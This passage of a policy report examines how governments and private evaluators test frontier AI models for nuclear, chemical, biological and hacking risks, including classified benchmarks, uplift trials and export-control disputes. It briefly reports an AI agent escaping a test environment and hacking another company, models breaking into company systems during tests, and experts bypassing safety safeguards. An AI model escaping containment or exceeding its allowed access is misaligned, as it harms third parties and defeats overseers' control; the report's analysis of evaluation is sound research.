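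The 96.2% accuracy figure is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts. In the hypothetical million prompts, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

The detection rate is also uncertain. With about 220 harmful prompts, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 91% to 97%. More importantly, Anthropic revised the classifier after seeing how it performed, and Axios reports that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test it. If the final score came from prompts that had guided the revisions, it would overstate how well the classifier handles new ones. Someone trying to avoid detection will also word things differently from a developer's staff writing examples of harmful questions.

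The classifier has also had a fairer trial than the synthetic test, in real use. During routine work, some of Anthropic's red teamers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. The red teamers did not know it was running, so they had not written the prompts with it in mind. But Anthropic did not report how many prompts they sent or whether any got through.

It did not publish a detection rate for ordinary users either, and one would be hard to measure. If ten conversations in a million are harmful and the classifier misses 5% of them, reviewers would have to read about two million unflagged conversations on average to find a single miss, even with NNSA's expertise.

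### What the developers and the agency have not published

The public knows much more about this classifier than about the tests that led to it. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published:

- a score, grade or pass mark from any of the classified tests
- how many questions or hours of red teaming a model went through
- how much more a person could achieve with Claude than with a search engine
- whether a result has ever delayed the release of a model
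- the list of risk indicators.

Some of this information could help a weapons programme, because a pass mark or a list of indicators might show what the government considers difficult. The names of the models NNSA has tested and the dates of the tests seem less useful to an adversary, and publishing them would at least show whether the agency was keeping up with new models.

The reports that developers publish with new models do little to fill the gap. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 summarises its findings on catastrophic risks under two headings: chemical and biological weapons, and the dangers of AI systems that act on their own. The summary has no nuclear heading. The section on biology and chemistry shows that a developer can publish detailed results about a weapons risk. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, and Anthropic published both the scale and the scores,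 including a zero from one of the chemists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the card for the next model, has sections on biology, autonomy and hacking but none on nuclear weapons, though it is mainly about what was new.

OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) had a separate section on testing the model for nuclear risks. The introduction to the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does not include nuclear weapons among the three dangers on which OpenAI rates its models, which are hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself.

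Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists nuclear and radiological information among the severe risks its framework covers, and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still has a capability level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also records that one developer, apparently Google DeepMind, tested for nuclear and radiological capabilities.

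If a developer publishes nothing about nuclear risk, readers who have only these reports cannot tell whether it tested its model and found little, left the matter to NNSA, or decided the danger was too remote to be worth a test.

### Whether knowledge is the obstacle

Some critics think that nuclear tests of chatbots measure the wrong thing. The basic science is about 80 years old, and much of it is in textbooks. They argue that a terrorist group cannot build a bomb because it cannot get enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a chatbot cannot supply either. If they are right, NNSA's staff are testing how well a model explains science that is of little use without the material.

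The Frontier Model Forum came to a similar view after running a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation in 2025. In a January 2026 paper, it described access to high-quality nuclear material as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor, ahead of hazardous knowledge. Experts at the workshops worried most about theft of material that someone might use in a device and sabotage that could release radiation. The Forum suggested that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites and materials may be a better focus than testing what AI models can do.

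The experts identified three ways a model might weaken security at nuclear sites: it could piece together scattered public information about a site, help an attacker plan, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. They regarded all three as theoretical. Nuclear sites have several independent layers of protection, with the strictest around the most dangerous material, so an attacker who defeats one layer still faces the others. The paper reports expert discussions, not experiments with models, and the Forum describes its findings as preliminary.

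Private evaluators could do much of this work. For example, they could invent a facility, scatter facts about it across hundreds of made-up documents, and test whether a model works out something the imaginary owner meant to keep private. They would not need a classified answer key because they would have made up the answer themselves.

But this would not remove the need for secrets altogether. The Forum acknowledges that much of the critical information about security procedures, weak points and likely threats is sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the site. Evaluators could run the test on the invented facility without that information, but someone who knows real facilities would have to judge whether the invented one was realistic. The Forum thinks nuclear security experts can describe credible threats to developers without revealing sensitive details, which is roughly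 what NNSA did with its list of indicators.

The Forum's proposal also concerns a different step from the one NNSA tests. To build a weapon, a group has to obtain the material and then make a working device from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining the material and, if it does, a 20% chance of making a working device. Its overall chance is 1 in 5,000. If a model raises the chance of making a working device to 40%, the overall chance doubles to 1 in 2,500, even though the material is just as hard to get.

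The critics are right that the overall chance is still small in this example, and that better guards would reduce it whatever information the model provides. Their case would be stronger if public knowledge were already enough. If a group with the material had a 90% chance of success without AI, even a perfect model could raise the overall chance by only about a ninth. The argument therefore depends on how hard the second step is using only public sources. The age of the science does not settle that, because practical details can remain secret even when the principle is in every textbook. Weapons experts with clearances are best able to judge the difficulty, and NNSA uses these experts to test the models.

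The material argument is also weaker for governments than for terrorists. A state with its own reactors or enrichment plants does not have to steal material from a guarded site. Its difficulties are more likely to be technical. Some involve producing the material, which also takes knowledge and falls under the definition of Restricted Data. Anthropic said the purpose of its work with NNSA was to assess "nuclear proliferation risks", a phrase that normally includes the spread of weapons to more states, which better security at civilian sites would do little to prevent.

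For these reasons, the Forum's research would complement the secret tests but could not replace them. The critics do have a good argument that if stolen material is the most likely route to a terrorist bomb, a government with a limited budget should probably spend more on protecting the material than on questioning chatbots. It could still afford some testing, because having a few cleared experts question a new model for a month costs a small fraction of what it costs to guard nuclear sites.

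## How much of chemical and biological testing needs secret data

The case for reserving tests for governments is weaker for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because scientists publish much of the relevant research, suppliers sell most of the equipment openly, and private firms and universities already test models in this field. Secret information could still affect which dangers evaluators look for, how they grade a model's answers, and how bad a result must be before anyone acts on it.

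### Why the field is more open

Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by guarding plutonium and enriched uranium. But biological agents come from nature, and people with modest resources can buy the equipment to work with them. Practical skill is therefore one of the main obstacles for a beginner, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025).

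Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and seldom write down. For example, a student can memorise every step of a cell-culture procedure and still kill the cells.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the importance of tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. His case shows that one determined amateur could do difficult chemistry, but it does not show how many others tried and failed.

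The law is also more permissive for biology than for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear subjects, so a private biologist's discovery does not become classified merely because it is dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no overarching US biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that covers certain agents and toxins. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts some high-risk experiments but does not prohibit purely computational research unless an "entity of concern" is involved.

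Private evaluators do face one legal risk. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, warns that weapons evaluations may violate export controls even when American companies run them in good faith and entirely within the United States. One reason is that US law can treat sharing controlled technical information with a foreign colleague as an export. Lawfare asks the executive branch to clarify the rules, which could largely fix the problem.

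### What the 2024 memorandum ordered

Biden's national security memorandum told agencies to start on classified tests for nuclear risks and hacking, but for chemical and biological weapons it asked first for a plan. The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) had 210 days, until late May 2025, to write a roadmap for future classified evaluations. They were to consult the Department of Defense and consider:

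- how many classified evaluations to run, on what scale and in what order
- how to protect sensitive or classified information during the tests
- how to keep the work going over time
- how to prevent anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development.

Homeland Security was to supply information on threats, help interpret the results and assess whether proposed classified evaluations were feasible. The Energy Department had until late July 2025 to set up a pilot project with the experts and facilities to run such tests. Officials had apparently not yet decided what a classified biology test would contain, or determined whether it would work.

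The memorandum showed more confidence in unclassified testing than in classified testing. It told the AI Safety Institute to seek to test at least two models before their release, partly to find out whether they could speed up the development of chemical or biological weapons. The institute also had to publish guidance for developers on measuring these abilities. Both tasks were due by late April 2025, a month before the roadmap for classified work.

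Homeland Security had already recommended that the government create standard test questions and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop observed that it was unclear what this would involve. Setting the thresholds is harder than writing the questions, because someone must decide how much help is too much.

It is not publicly clear whether the agencies finished the roadmap or opened the pilot before the memorandum was rescinded. The roadmap was for the president's national security adviser, and the memorandum did not ask for a public version, so the lack of public information is weak evidence either way.

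### Why a test could look like a weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban these weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the science, notes that member countries must prevent the development and use of any chemical or biological weapon. Both treaties allow research for peaceful or protective purposes, so whether an experiment is legal can depend on why someone did it.

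Suppose government scientists ask a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, then test the best answer in a laboratory. If the answer works, they will have made a more dangerous pathogen, even though they may only have wanted to grade the model. Without the laboratory work, they would still have a ranked list of promising ideas. A foreign government that learned of the project could reasonably ask what the list was for, and secrecy would make any answer harder to believe. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could verify the answer.

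NNSA does not have this problem when it tests AI models on nuclear weapons. The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons and employs people to design them, so it is unsurprising that those people also grade a model's answers about warheads.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that private researchers who study how AI could help with weapons could inadvertently violate national security laws or the two treaties. They therefore often rely on harmless proxy tests.

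The treaties remove part of the advantage a government might otherwise have. A government cannot freely run the experiment that would best show whether a model's advice works, and a university can run the harmless substitute just as well. If officials want secret tests on real threats, they could reduce suspicion by limiting the tests to written answers and publishing the rules for them.

### What US agencies do now

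CAISI leads the work. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks alongside agencies with expertise in biological threats. The Johns Hopkins center considers this similar to a provision in Biden's memorandum. The TRAINS Taskforce includes staff from the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security.

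In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the companies' models would be tested in classified environments. CAISI's priorities include biosecurity, chemical weapons and hacking. But a test run on a classified computer can still use textbook questions, so the setting alone does not show that the chemical or biological tests depend on secret data.

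The best public example of CAISI's chemical work is DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a private company, developed the questions with CAISI, which the government had recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them.

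Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. Their accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered anyway. Scale's researchers expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The government chose chemistry after Scale asked which national security subject to start with. Scale contributed expertise in writing tests and has kept the questions private. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government must interpret the results and make the policy decisions, but that Scale could build similar tests in any field officials cared about. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but DualChem does show that officials can choose which danger to test for while a private firm does most of the testing.

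This testing depends on developers' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that Congress had not passed any law giving an agency broad authority to regulate AI, either in general or in biology.

### Britain's tests

UK AISI has published a much fuller account of its chemical and biological tests. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems.

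Its simplest tests are two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on chemistry and one on biology. They cover experimental design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. As a baseline, people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience answered the same questions and scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The best models now beat the biology experts by about 60% in relative terms, which means a score of about 61%.

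Models do even better at explaining why an experiment has gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on biology questions of this kind, and the most advanced models scored a little over 80%. Some questions include photographs, because a beginner may not know how to describe a problem in words. Models first beat experts on the questions with photographs in mid-2025.

In a harder test, a model must write a full laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks something essential. UK AISI also had people carry out selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024.

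UK AISI then tested whether this helps people without scientific training. Participants with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. UK AISI doesn't report the two groups' success rates, so the odds don't show how many more people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% in the other group, less than three times the success rate.

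UK AISI says less about what happens when novices try the work themselves. In its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Heavy users may have been more diligent, and UK AISI does not say how a group without a model performed.

UK AISI has also tried to defeat developers' safeguards against biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. They have got past the safeguards of every system they have tested. UK AISI cautions that a high rate of answered requests does not show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

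The institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, withholds the names of some tasks, and does not compare specific models or developers. This limits what outsiders can check, but it is ordinary confidentiality that private evaluators also use. The baseline experts needed scientific qualifications, but nothing in the published design required them to know state secrets.

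Secret information may still have influenced which tasks UK AISI chose. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. UK AISI has also published work with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, but that work concerned cyber defence and the reporting of flaws in safeguards.

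Its latest biological studies, from October 2026, cover specialised tools as well as chatbots. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly available protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. The other tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which would make restricting access to the originals less effective.

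### Trials with beginners

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers were off, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

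The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Participants with models succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further through most of the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

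So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

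The trial probably understates what a determined person could do now, because its models date from mid-2025 and many participants struggled to get accurate help from them. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made the work easier than a real project.

Models help much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. On a difficult virology test, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares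 published trials, lists 57 participants for this study.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from this contrast that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. But it also cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. The findings are compatible because a beginner can fail to follow accurate guidance.

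The Los Alamos laboratory has run a small trial with OpenAI. OpenAI initially announced a plan to test GPT-4o's ability to help people in a laboratory through vision and voice. Volunteers found that version distracting, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues switched to OpenAI's o1 model for the final study.

Ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. Five used o1 and the internet, and the other five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

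With so few people, that gap is weak evidence that o1 helped. If o1 made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the o1 group about 26% of the time. Experts also gave hints to participants who were stuck, so the success rates are hard to apply to someone working alone. After a second attempt, four of the five participants with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the other group, but the attempts it describes add up to two successes.

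The paper describes its results as consistent with uplift, but says the study was too small for statistical significance. Los Alamos National Laboratory was less careful five months earlier in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which said the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills. The study is more useful as a guide to running such trials than as evidence of uplift. It also shows that a weapons laboratory can publish a complete biological test that uses a common procedure and produces a result an instrument can check.

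Developers also run trials, and some are hard to learn from. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices used either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. They had five hours and did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, which are reasons to call the result inconclusive. Because participants relied only on their assigned model, the trial also could not compare either model with an internet search.

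### Question sets from private evaluators

Developers also use question sets and computer tasks from outside specialists. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which major AI companies use, is a set of tasks that require both biology and software skills. Leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In one test in a real laboratory, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that made a robot assemble DNA.

Private firms also write tests directly about weapons. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a question set that two such firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, wrote on bacterial threats. In his memorandum, Biden called for a government roadmap for similar work.

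Other tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the best openly downloadable model refused fewer than half of the test's prompts on dangerous biological topics. SecureBio estimates that openly downloadable models are only about four months behind closed models in ability, so strong safeguards on closed models may delay misuse but not prevent it.

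### What secret information could change

Secrets would matter in different places for each kind of test. The table gives a judgement based on the published designs.

| Kind of test | Choice of threat | Grading | Danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science question sets | Could shift the topics | Rarely needs secrets | Could change it |
| Laboratory trials with harmless materials | Could change the skill or the participants | Needs none | Could change it |
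| Written plans for a real weapon | Could change the scenario | Needs secrets for some steps | Could change it |
| Safeguard tests | Could add topics | Needs none to count refusals | Could change it |

Secret information could help most often in choosing which threat to test for. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift is hard to define without specifying the attacker's identity, goals and resources. Most open trials are designed around a lone beginner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that information on states' use of AI is often classified. A state programme would employ trained scientists, who do not need a model to teach them how to grow cells. An agency more worried about states might instead test whether a model speeds up experts.

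Intelligence could also correct a bias in what evaluators choose to test. According to the 2025 edition of the safety report, AI risk assessments often concentrate on catastrophes such as pandemics and overlook chemical weapons and toxins. The published trials described here are all biological. Officials can help correct this while disclosing little, since they can ask for a chemistry test, as they did with Scale, without explaining why.

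AI developers also have information about threats because they can see how people use their models. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. The Congressional Research Service adds that the company did not assert that these scientists intended harm. An agency may learn of such use only if developers share what they find.

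Graders need secret data less often. In the harmless laboratory trials, an instrument can show whether the cells are alive or the DNA has the right sequence. Specialists with doctorates can mark questions on published science. Grading is harder for steps that have no civilian use, because medical researchers have good reasons to publish how they grow and study a pathogen but little reason to study how to turn it into a weapon. Governments that once had weapons programmes may hold the only reliable evidence on those steps, and the treaties forbid repeating the experiments.

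A private grader could therefore mark the earlier parts of a weapons plan correctly but be confidently wrong about the later parts. CAISI could measure how often this happens by asking specialists with and without clearances to grade the same answers. If the two groups disagreed on only a few questions, private firms could run most of the test and send those questions to a cleared panel.

Thresholds are the weakest part of both public and private testing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards as a precaution, because the model's results had improved and the company could no longer rule out serious help with weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines whether company tests of this kind measure the danger of amateurs developing biological weapons. A high score on virology questions is worrying,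 but it does not show how likely an attack is.

Part of the missing information is how many people are trying to make a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 5% chance of success without a model and a 7% chance with one. If one group tries every ten years, the model adds an average of one success every 500 years. If 50 groups try every year, it adds an average of one a year. A trial with volunteers could not show which case is real, because the uplift is the same in both. Intelligence agencies might be able to estimate the number of groups, though probably only roughly.

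The right threshold also depends on other defences. A White House policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check their customers and the sequences they order, according to the Congressional Research Service. If those checks work, a model's written advice is less dangerous. An agency could test the suppliers secretly and consider the results when it sets the threshold for AI models.

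The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, proposes that licensed private auditors enforce biological safeguards on frontier models and that the government define the safety outcomes. Under such a system, officials could use classified intelligence to decide how much uplift to tolerate and give auditors only the resulting limit. The auditors could measure uplift with harmless materials and volunteers, as Active Site did.

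## The National Security Agency's classified benchmark for hacking ability

The US government has come closer to making a secret test of hacking ability part of how companies release AI models than it has for any weapons risk. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model from the public and shared a preview with about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the job of deciding which models are dangerously good at hacking.

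The order's testing provisions cover only "advanced cyber capabilities". They would not cover a model that gave excellent advice on nerve agents but was poor at hacking. Only the separate work on nuclear, chemical and biological risks could identify that danger.

### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified test and a voluntary arrangement with developers. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, share the work. They must consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, but Commerce does not lead. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that officials had pushed for traditional national security agencies to take charge.

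The process runs as follows:

1. The agencies measure a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. They share the assessment with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own score.
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
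4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The wording is not entirely clear about what the director determines. Strictly, the sentence refers to the threshold, but DiMolfetta takes it to include the decision on each model, which is also the more practical reading.

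The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, which may be well before release to the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long partners can have access before the public does. A covered model could therefore stay with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely, if its developer agreed.

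An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it, and his adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter 30-day period because developers could take part without delaying their releases. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) questions whether 30 days is long enough for testers and developers to agree on how serious a problem is and then fix it. The order does not specify what happens if the government hasn't finished by then.

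Under its last clause, section 3 cannot be read as authorizing a compulsory licence or any requirement to get approval before releasing a model. The order also cites no specific statute for its testing scheme, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory without a statute.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a developer can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label. He reads the order correctly, although the label alone creates no legal duty. The label may also help a developer find customers, because another part of the order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

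The NSA's power to label models is also limited by its access to them. It can test a released model as any customer would, but it can access an unreleased one only if the developer cooperates. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers as a possible gap in the scheme. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

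### What followed

The agencies met their deadline, or came close to it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the details of the tests were final, according to the official. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. In the preceding days, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

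At a White House meeting the next day, officials discussed the framework with leading developers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. Early testing is more valuable for these models because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic later showed.

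Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". DiMolfetta notes that this could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it for security testing. Kosiba did not name any company or disclose whether the agency had received an unreleased model.

The NSA also wants the models for its own work. A presidential directive of 5 June requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. According to New York Times reporting cited by DiMolfetta, the NSA was already using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA therefore has an actual conflict of interest, because it both tests and uses the models.

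CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, a week after Hale had reported the lawsuit over it. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported on 25 September that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. That would delay testing by one of the few other governments able to check American results. A few days later, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

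On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or describe the benchmark's role, so it is unclear whether any failed a test or whether officials objected for another reason.

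### How voluntary the system is

Two events in June 2026 shaped how developers understood the word "voluntary". Neither resulted from the classified benchmark, which officials had until August to build.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public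 the next day.

The legal basis was export control law, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

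This kind of notice is called an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Using one to restrict an AI model was new in that Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled technology, and treated letting a foreigner send it a question over the internet as an export.

The second step is more doubtful. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's weights or code. The government might reply that a rival could train its own model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. But the regulations don't treat showing a finished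 program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

The factual basis was also in dispute. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that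 CAISI makes such assessments and acknowledged that the letter had not gone through an interagency review.

A classified benchmark might not have settled the dispute over how well Fable's safeguards kept the public from using its hacking ability. The benchmark measures what a model can do, and nobody disputed that the model behind Fable and Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. If the NSA tested the two with their safeguards removed, they should get the same score, although only Fable was meant for the public.

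The government treated OpenAI more gently. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of science policy asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the public release followed that month.

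Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position, and cited a government request rather than a legal order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), however, the company wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | NSA benchmark programme |
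|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The commerce secretary | Two White House offices | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Basis | Export control law | A request | Executive Order 14409 |
| Could the developer refuse? | Only by defying the order or challenging it | Yes, in law | Yes, in law |
| Effect on release | Fable 5 off for everyone for almost three weeks; Mythos 5 back for some US organisations after two | About 20 companies at first | Up to 30 days' early government access |

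The three are legally separate, but Kessler linked them. Asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the June order. Hearing this from the official who controls export licences gives a developer a strong reason to volunteer. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. The organisation opposes the administration politically, but Kessler's testimony supports its main point.

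The government has a reasonable case for being able to act. The Center for AI Safety observes that if people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, the danger might be large enough to prompt intervention in any other technology. Anthropic wants officials to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. The present system's weakness is that a developer can follow the order's voluntary route and still not know whether the Commerce Department will use its other powers. A court might strike down those powers, but the company would lose customers long before a judge ruled.

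### Measuring hacking ability in public

Anyone with the technical skill can measure much of a model's hacking ability, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. For example, an evaluator can hide a random string of characters on a locked-down machine and ask the model to retrieve it. If the model returns the right string, it broke in. Grading the answer requires no classified information, whereas a test of nuclear weapons knowledge may need a weapons designer to judge whether an explanation is correct.

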